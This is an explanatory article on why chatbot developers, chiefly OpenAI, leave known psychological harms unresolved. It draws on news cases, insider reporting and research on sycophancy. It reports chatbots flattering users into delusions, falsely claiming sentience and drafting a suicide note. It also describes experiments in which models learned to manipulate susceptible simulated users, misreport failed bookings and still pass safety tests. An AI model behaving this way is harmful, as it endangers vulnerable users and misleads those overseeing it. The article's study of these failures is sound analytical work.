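# Why AI developers leave known psychological harms from chatbots unresolved

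## What the harms are and what it means to leave them unresolved

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer typed or spoken messages in fluent language. People use them for work and schoolwork, and many also confide in them. Since 2024, news outlets, clinicians and courts have dealt with a growing number of cases in which someone became delusional, grew dependent on a chatbot or died by suicide after long conversations with one. Some developers had heard of such problems, or predicted them, months or years before they released a remedy. Companies and their critics give different reasons for the delay.

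Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and depressed, but neither they nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. Months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log with NPR, whose account appears in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist named Harry. The prompt also told it to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, according to the television station WKBW. ChatGPT suggested a therapist, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line anyway, but Reiley says it never assessed how likely her daughter was to act on her suicidal thoughts. When Rottenberg asked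 it to write a suicide note, it refused twice and complied the third time.

Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. In a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), Reiley wrote that Harry did not kill Sophie but that AI "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst".

### Four kinds of harm

Psychological harm here means damage to a user's mental state or behaviour linked to chatbot use. It takes several forms, and one person can suffer more than one.

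Reinforced delusion is the harm documented in the most detail. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. In a delusional spiral, chatbot and user strengthen such a belief together over a long exchange. Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, spent about three weeks in one, convinced that he had found a world-changing mathematical formula. Fortune (2025) reported that he had no history of mental illness and that he stopped believing it partly by consulting Gemini. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbot messages showed markers of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. In about a fifth, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

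A chatbot mishandles suicidal intent when it encourages self-harm, supplies a method, helps the person hide their state, or fails to steer them towards someone who can help. Giving a crisis number is, alone, weak evidence that a chatbot responded well. Rottenberg's log shows that she received one, but nobody knows whether she called it. In the logs that Moore and colleagues read, chatbots mostly acknowledged suicidal feelings, but encouraged self-harm in a small number of cases.

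Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces other people or duties. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines it similarly, so heavy use alone does not qualify. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), written by clinicians, lists signs such as compulsive use, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from human contact. All of these can occur without any message that a reviewer would call unsafe.

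The last form is sexual or manipulative exchanges with minors, such as when a chatbot plays the lover of someone under 18 or exploits a child's attachment to keep the conversation going. Role-play that is permitted with adults can harm a child, so a developer that does not know which users are children cannot reliably prevent this harm. The suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had used the role-play service Character.AI, drew wide attention to the dangers for minors. The company later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

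### What is disputed about causation

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Among that many people, a large number would develop psychosis or attempt suicide in any given year even if they never used a chatbot, so the number of ill users alone cannot show that the chatbot made them ill. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites one estimate from earlier studies that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's users resemble the general population, 50 to 150 million of them would be prone to delusions before the product had affected anyone's beliefs.

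The timing of cases suggests that chatbots contribute to the harm but doesn't establish it. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group had collected. In the accounts that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April OpenAI had released an unusually sycophantic update and let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. But chatbot use was also growing, which the researchers point out could produce the same cluster. A study of hospital records, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found that chatbot conversations which worsened psychosis were most common among patients in their first episode. This finding is equally consistent with two explanations: chatbots trigger illness in vulnerable people, or people who are already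 falling ill take new preoccupations to a chatbot.

Perhaps the most plausible claim is that chatbots amplify psychological problems that have already begun. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a chatbot mirrors the user's language, builds content around their concerns and validates the result without checking it against reality.

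A developer can recognize a bad reply without settling the dispute over whether chatbots cause harm. For example, ChatGPT should not write a suicide note for a user, whether or not the user would otherwise have lived. Causation matters more for deciding how urgent a fix is and whether it worked, because a company could reduce the number of bad replies without anyone learning whether fewer people were harmed.

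The companies hold much of the evidence that could narrow the dispute. Reiley wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has declined to share them without those users' consent, and has said that experts "also aren't sure what to do" about suicide and chatbots. Reiley replied that researchers have been asking for exactly this data, Giacomazzo reported in October 2026 in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. The privacy objection has some force, since Rottenberg had asked for secrecy in a prompt. But Moore and colleagues studied logs under ethics review, and a support group removed identifying details from some of them first. A similar arrangement would address much of the objection.

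### How companies train and release a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict the next words in a vast body of text, then train it further to hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that later training for ChatGPT. Engineers show the model examples of ideal answers. Then they have it write answers to many prompts, score those answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine measures of whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's written rules and appeals to users. Preference training is the part that pushes a model towards answers people rate highly or choose over others. It can make a model sycophantic, because people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy.

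Developers keep training a model after releasing it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year. Before each update, staff ran evaluations (repeatable tests of a model's behaviour), and experienced employees chatted with the new version to judge how it felt to use. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch. In spring 2025 these focused on harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of randomly chosen users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Such a test can measure retention, the share of users who come back each day or week.

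Research teams build candidate models, safety teams test them and study risky conversations, product managers answer for usage, and executives set the goals they all work towards. These groups all have a say in the outcome and can disagree, as they did over the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some expert testers thought the candidate felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have supported their concern. The A/B test results were good, and the company launched the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but their account and OpenAI's both leave out who made the final decision.

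OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It first changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, and then spent about 24 hours restoring an earlier version. Other safeguards take longer to build. A company can retrain the model, or use a classifier (a program that labels messages, for example as showing suicidal intent) to send some conversations to a safer model. It can also add product features, such as reminders to take a break.

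### Where a harm can stall

A harm counts as known once people inside the company have heard of it, predicted it or measured it. A known harm is unresolved if the company hasn't released a fix, or has released one that leaves much of the harm in place. Progress toward a fix can stall at three points.

The company may not notice the harm. In spring 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. A conversation like Rottenberg's could run for months without anyone at the company looking at it. But a company can miss particular cases and still know about the harm, if an employee predicted the general problem years earlier.

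A company may also notice a harm and not act on it. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance but that their work was not yet part of the release process. Almost six months later, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

The third possibility is a partial fix. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it went back to a March version, which Altman's public comments implied was also too sycophantic. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature directly relevant to Rottenberg's case, an optional setting called Trusted Contact that lets a user name someone the company may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it was a small step in the right direction, but that a user can get round it by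 opening another account.

### Four explanations and what they predict

One explanation for the delays is that the harms are hard to remove without causing others. OpenAI lists long conversations among the situations where its safeguards fall short. A second explanation is that the harms are hard to measure. Dangerous conversations are a very small share of the total, so a detector that catches most of them will also flag many harmless ones, and developers may not know how large a problem is or whether a change has helped. A third is that safety teams have too few people or too little authority. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group unable to keep up with disturbing messages. A fourth is that safer chatbots lose users and therefore revenue. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business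 model is to keep people engaged for as long as possible.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Repairs come slowly even at companies that try hard, and they create new problems | A company leaves a cheap, effective repair unused |
| Measurement | Repairs follow soon after a company gets a usable measure | A company has the numbers, or could easily get them, and still waits |
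| Staffing | Employees raise alarms that nobody has the time or power to act on, and repairs speed up when teams grow | Harms persist where a large safety team can block a launch |
| Revenue | Delays are longest where a repair reduces use, and companies bring back popular features that carry risks | Companies accept lasting losses of users for safety without outside pressure |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and some are hard to separate. If a fix makes a chatbot colder towards everyone, the same change will be a side effect to engineers and lost business to sales staff. Staffing is partly a company's own choice, so a small safety team may be the cause of a delay or a sign of priorities that would have caused it anyway. Cases where a company could measure the harm and had a workable fix will be the most informative, because technical difficulty and poor measurement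 then explain very little.

### The evidence and its weaknesses

First-hand testimony shows what harms can happen but is almost no help in estimating how often they do. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied came from people who had sought out a place to report harm, and nobody verified the events. Trained raters agreed only moderately on which accounts described delusions. Two of the researchers have OpenAI funding for unrelated work, and another runs the support group that supplied the accounts. Press stories are also selective, because journalists pick striking cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* warns against treating families' and reporters' descriptions of dependence as clinical findings.

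Insider reporting is the best evidence of how developers make decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation. Some spoke with the company's permission. Others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, which makes their motives and positions in the company hard to judge. There are fewer comparable accounts of other developers, so a harm that seems unique to OpenAI may only be better documented there.

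Court filings can make internal documents public, but a complaint presents one side's case. When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, they alleged that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death. That remains an allegation unless a court finds it proved or OpenAI admits it. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose which messages to quote.

AI companies can see far more conversations than any outsider, but they also decide what to count. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate depends on the company's own definitions and detection methods, and OpenAI warns that such figures may change substantially as those develop. OpenAI also reports improvements, which it measures as a reduction in replies that break its own guidelines. The clinicians it hired to judge replies agreed with one another 71% to 77%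 of the time.

Outside audits avoid that conflict of interest. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five areas. When RAND researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about suicide, the chatbots generally avoided the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still do harm, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). But auditors usually write their own prompts and see only the replies. A short test can miss harm that builds over weeks, and a failed test does not show whether anyone at the company already knew about the problem.

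## The case that the harms are hard to remove without causing others

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not set out to build chatbots that flatter people into delusion. The flattery comes from the same training that makes chatbots pleasant and useful, so a company can't simply remove it, and any attempt to suppress it may damage something that other users value. This is the developers' best defence. Experiments support it well for some of the harms, but hardly at all for some of the delays in addressing them.

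### How preference training produces flattery

The scores in preference training usually come from a second model, the reward model, which developers train to predict which of two replies human raters will pick. A small bias among the raters can pass into the reward model and grow when developers then train the chatbot to get high scores.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested whether raters favored replies that agreed with the user. They used 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labeled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers then estimated which features the raters had rewarded. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. But the effect was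 mild. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 also often scored agreeable replies above truthful ones. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, comparing persuasive replies that agreed with the user against truthful corrections. The agreeable reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but it still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

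Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of the final step. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) Developers typically maximize the reward while penalizing the chatbot for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the solution is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

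where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimizes. In the standard reward model, the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and raters pick the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the model agrees 27% of the time. With β at 4, the multiplier is 1.5 to the fourth power, about 5, and the model agrees 56% of the time, so most of its replies endorse the false belief even though raters preferred the correction 40% of the time.

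The same formula reduces flattery when raters prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues measured how often each case arises, using factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. They had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the best-scoring reply from increasingly large batches increased sycophancy on those questions and decreased it on the others. This may be why Sharma and colleagues had found that stronger optimization made some kinds of sycophancy worse and others better.

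Human raters may be less to blame than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated sycophancy from warranted agreement with users in three sets of human ratings. Raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, by 8.6 on the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and by only 1.5 in the Community Alignment dataset, which sampled raters across five countries. Much of the preference came from cases where the user had a valid point. When users made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters still preferred validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it. A developer can therefore change how much flattery it rewards by changing which raters it asks and how it asks them.

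Replacing human raters with an AI judge can cause other problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on 20 such sets of rules. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its replies on average, against 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is small, and the researchers chose the qualities because they were likely to produce one. Still, a developer could easily write "be supportive" into its training and get some flattery it didn't ask for.

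### When users supply the reward

Paid raters usually judge conversations they have no stake in. Developers can also train on feedback from users, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of its April 2025 update. The conversation then contains clues about the person who will score the model's responses.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what can happen when a chatbot is trained on user feedback. They started with a Llama model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give the feedback. In one scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist and users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot began encouraging users to act on the urge after only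 a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made the scenario more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from hints about their character, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice.

Neither of two obvious remedies worked reliably. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in a scenario about booking travel, a chatbot that would otherwise have learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

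The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference vanished when only 2% of users were susceptible. A developer could honestly report good average results while its product harmed a small group. But all the users were simulated, and the experiment doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to single people out. Developers can also choose not to train on this kind of feedback, or to treat it with great suspicion, and the experiment is an argument for doing so.

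### Warmth and accuracy

People who are lonely or frightened generally want a kind reply. Training a model to be kind can make it less truthful, even when no rater or user is scoring its replies.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) first circulated in July 2025 and appeared in Nature the following April. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts and meaning the same. They trained GPT-4o and four open models of different sizes on the rewritten replies. They then tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

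The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 on the medical questions. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, someone says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat.

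Retraining a model on any data can have odd side effects, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who tested only for refusals would have missed the damage.

This is good evidence that friendliness and accuracy conflict, most sharply for the people a developer would most want to protect. But the researchers tested questions with factual answers, and few conversations with suicidal or delusional users turn on questions like that. They also used one fairly simple training method. They suggest that developers might do better with examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though nobody knows yet whether that would work.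 Friendliness reduces accuracy if a developer does nothing about it, but nobody has yet shown that the loss is unavoidable.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of its safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI said, for example, that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

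A chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Because a language model's basic skill is continuing a text in a way that fits, a long conversation tends to weaken the habits it learned in training. If the chatbot has treated a user's theory as a historic discovery for 200 messages, sudden doubt would fit poorly with the conversation, so the chatbot is less likely to express it in message 201.

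*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It modelled how delusional content passes between chatbot and user, and found that the chatbot's consistency with its own previous replies did the most to sustain it. This consistency mattered substantially more than the chatbot's mirroring of the user, which is what people usually mean when they blame sycophancy. But users normally want an assistant that remembers what it said an hour ago and doesn't contradict it, so a developer that weakened consistency across the board would make the product worse at nearly everything else.

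The subject of a conversation, as well as its length, can affect how closely a model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this by tracking the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B in 100 conversations on each type of subject, with GPT-5 playing the user. Qwen stayed in character while helping with code or writing, but drifted much further when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware, even though nobody was trying to trick it. Those are two of the most common themes in the conversations that have ended badly.

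*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversation length affects safety. The researchers took real chatbot conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, replayed sections to newer models, and judged what each model said next. With up to 20 messages of history, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the cases where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts. When the 350 messages before those were included, the rate was 41.1%. Length seems to matter in its own right. After the researchers controlled for the chatbot's earlier behavior, each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four points. They found no clear effect on sycophancy.

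Those percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the team picked passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The judge was a language model, and its method had matched human labels 78% of the time. But neither weakness has much effect on the comparison between short and long histories.

A model can also detect a user's distress without acting on it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested models on matched conversations in which a user's distress rose, with and without a delusional story around it. When asked directly, the models recognized the distress about equally well in both. Every model failed to act on it in fewer than 6% of conversations without the story, but some stopped acting on it when the story was present. Better detection alone would therefore not have fixed those models. The failures were concentrated in smaller open models, which suggests that developers can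 overcome this problem.

### Risk without a dangerous message

Many safeguards look for a dangerous message, but some dangerous conversations don't contain one. A question about how much of a medicine is harmful might come from a nurse, a worried parent, or someone who wrote in a separate chat the day before that they could see no future. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this difficulty and says OpenAI wants to connect such signals without overreacting in ordinary conversations. To do so, a system has to carry information about someone's mental state from one chat to another, which many users would reasonably dislike.

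Delusions are harder still, because replies that each look harmless can together reinforce them. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found this pattern in conversations with simulated users. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a user who says they can drive around the clock because they realized, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible. A clinician might suspect mania, but OpenAI said ChatGPT might take the claim as playful, respond with curiosity and subtly reinforce it.

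*AI Psychosis* found, however, that the chatbot amplified delusional language less when it adjusted its replies to signs of the user's state. This is encouraging, but the users were simulated, so the study can't establish whether a real person in the middle of a delusion would accept the change of tone or open another chat.

### What stricter chatbots cost

The crudest remedy is to have the chatbot refuse, or recite a hotline number, at the first sign of distress. This would have prevented some terrible replies, but it would also turn away people who want to talk about a bad week, novelists writing about a suicidal character, and parents trying to understand what their child has told them.

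Refusing to help someone in real trouble has its own risks. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generic disclaimer can feel invalidating and, in a crisis, may leave the person without help that could have gotten them through it. Human care is often unavailable, and the paper cites an estimate that 11 years pass between the first symptoms of a mental illness and the start of treatment.

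Some users say that a chatbot has helped them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and about 30 of them (3%) reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and it could not reach anyone who had died or stopped using the app because of harm it caused. It deserves about the same weight as the collected accounts of harm. But a developer that made its chatbot refuse all conversations about suicidal thoughts would run a real risk of harming people like those 30 students.

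Developers can't settle how a chatbot should reply by asking clinicians, because clinicians can disagree. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use shared instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each gave a coherent reason for their ratings. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores would train a chatbot towards a compromise that none of them would practise.

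Other studies have found closer agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide risk, and their agreement was 0.77 after correction for chance. The two studies used different statistics, so the numbers can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large. The psychiatrists in the earlier study rated isolated replies on broad five-point scales, while the clinicians in the later one judged whole conversations and sorted the chatbot's conduct into a few defined categories, which probably made agreement easier. Still, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

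*SAFE-Teen* (2026) had a similar problem when ten clinicians rated chatbots' conversations with simulated adolescents. Two training sessions helped the clinicians apply the scoring rules, but they still struggled to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

A developer can fairly say that experts would not all agree on one policy for sad or ambiguous conversations, but that does not excuse a clear failure such as a chatbot drafting a suicide note.

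### Treating adults as adults

Sam Altman opposes tight restrictions on adult users as a matter of principle. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, a September 2025 post, he wrote that OpenAI wants people to be able to use its tools as they like, within very broad bounds of safety, and that staff call this treating "our adult users like adults". He wrote that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should if an adult asks, and that it should not explain how to die by suicide but should help an adult write a story in which a character does. Teenagers would get stricter rules. A month later he said that OpenAI's mental health precautions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and that the company would relax them. The plan for an adult mode followed from the same principle.

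Adults don't need a software company's permission to read bleak novels, join strange religions or take up obsessive hobbies. Most people who discuss dark subjects with a chatbot are in no danger, and a rule that treats them all as patients is insulting. It may also be counterproductive if it drives them to a less careful product. OpenAI has no medical relationship with its users, and many would object if it started to diagnose them.

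The argument from respect for adults' autonomy assumes that users choose what they get. That is true of someone who asks for a grim short story, but much less true of Allan Brooks, who wanted to know whether his mathematics was right. An honest answer would have respected his autonomy more than praise did, so respect for adults is a reason to remove sycophancy.

A second difficulty is that someone who is manic or suicidal may want things today that they would reject next month. Laws and doctors in most countries make some allowance for this, but people disagree about how much a chatbot should. An optional feature avoids most of the dispute, because an adult who names an emergency contact while well is exercising the freedom that Altman wants to protect.

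His principle also depends on knowing who is an adult. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it had specified one ideal behaviour for all users and had added protections for minors as ChatGPT grew. Under a single set of rules, relaxing a restriction for novelists also relaxed it for 14-year-olds, so part of the conflict between freedom and safety came from the product's design.

### Where the argument runs out

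Difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, companies would have taken the easy measures early and got stuck on the hard ones, and OpenAI's record in 2025 doesn't appear to fit that pattern.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former US government technology officials, notes that OpenAI released its April 2025 update without a specific test for sycophancy, even though public datasets for measuring it existed. Sharma and colleagues had published one in October 2023. One simple part of it compares a chatbot's feedback on a poem or an argument with its feedback on the same text after the user says they wrote it. OpenAI's published rules for its models already said "don't be sycophantic", but the company was not checking whether a new version met that goal.

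Even a rough test would have had a decent chance of catching the problem with OpenAI's April update, which flattered users so broadly that they were posting examples within days. Running a test also takes far less work than fixing the problems it finds. A defender of OpenAI could reply that the public tests were poor, since Williams and colleagues had shown that a manipulative model could pass them. That would be a strong answer if the update had singled out a few vulnerable people.

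The developers' case holds up reasonably well for training methods. A partial remedy was possible by 2023, when Sharma and colleagues made Anthropic's reward model less favourable to flattery by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. But it is uncertain whether such a remedy would have kept everything else that users liked. Shapira and colleagues call it "relatively straightforward" to reduce sycophancy if a developer has a reliable detector of agreement, because training can then penalize agreement directly. However, they warn that real detectors make mistakes, which a model may learn to exploit during training, and they have not tested their own correction on a full training run.

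Developers have also made the problem harder by adding memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph user profile, like one a memory feature might supply, and inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, so a large one isn't inevitable. The study used invented users and test questions, so the real effect of memory may be smaller. But developers don't have to offer memory, and OpenAI extended ChatGPT's in April 2025, before it had a release test for sycophancy.

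Difficulty is least convincing as an explanation when the delayed feature is simple. In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said parental controls were coming soon and that it was exploring emergency contacts. It was considering two versions of the contact feature. In one, ChatGPT would contact someone the user had chosen if the case was severe. That is hard to get right, since a false alarm could expose a private conversation or alert someone who makes matters worse. The other was a button that lets users message or call a saved contact, with some suggested wording. The button needs no detector or retraining, and it takes nothing away from the novelist or the person who just wants to talk.

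## The case that developers could not measure the harms

A button for calling a friend works without anyone knowing which users need it, but most other safeguards require a company to recognize worrying conversations, count them, and check whether the count falls after a change. Developers can argue that they acted late because they couldn't do this. That explains the delay well for some harms but poorly for the plainest warning signs, which OpenAI could have counted sooner.

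### What a company sees by default

Chatbot companies routinely record when people log in, how many messages they send, whether they pay, which replies they rate and when they come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley told them this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

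Usage and retention figures don't show a user's state of mind. Someone who opens ChatGPT 40 times a day may be writing software, or may believe he has been chosen to save the world. A user who stops coming back may have lost interest, switched to Gemini, recovered from a delusion or died, and all four look the same in the retention figures.

A company that relies only on user ratings can mistake potentially harmful conversations for successes. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

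A company can also survey its users about their wellbeing. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, and one of the researchers described the work to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness". The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more. But growth in heavy use, which looks good in the usage figures, could mean that more users are doing badly.

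A company's richest evidence of psychological harm is the text of users' conversations with its chatbot. OpenAI stores ChatGPT conversations by default, but it can't learn from them until it decides what to look for.

### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a small percentage was a lot of people.

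| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

To make such estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what worrying conversations look like and reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5 was released in August, a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analyzed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI called the analysis initial. One user can be counted under several headings, so the rows can't be added up to get a total.

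OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, where two people answering at random would agree half the time. This agreement doesn't measure how reliable these estimates are, because they depend on whether a user was psychotic or suicidal. OpenAI did not publish a comparable figure for that judgment alongside the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how often its detection system would match a clinician's opinion.

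The estimates also don't measure how often ChatGPT caused harm, since many of these people would presumably have been ill or suicidal without it. To estimate how many ChatGPT made worse, OpenAI would need to know how similar people fared without it, or with a different version. The estimates miss some harm too, because a user can act on terrible advice without writing anything that looks like a symptom. OpenAI's guide treats isolated delusions as less severe than psychosis or mania, so someone like Allan Brooks, who believed he had discovered a world-changing formula, might not have counted towards the 0.07%.

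A weekly share isn't enough to calculate a yearly one, either. The total over a year would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The actual total is somewhere between these, and only a company that follows users over time could determine it.

### Newer figures

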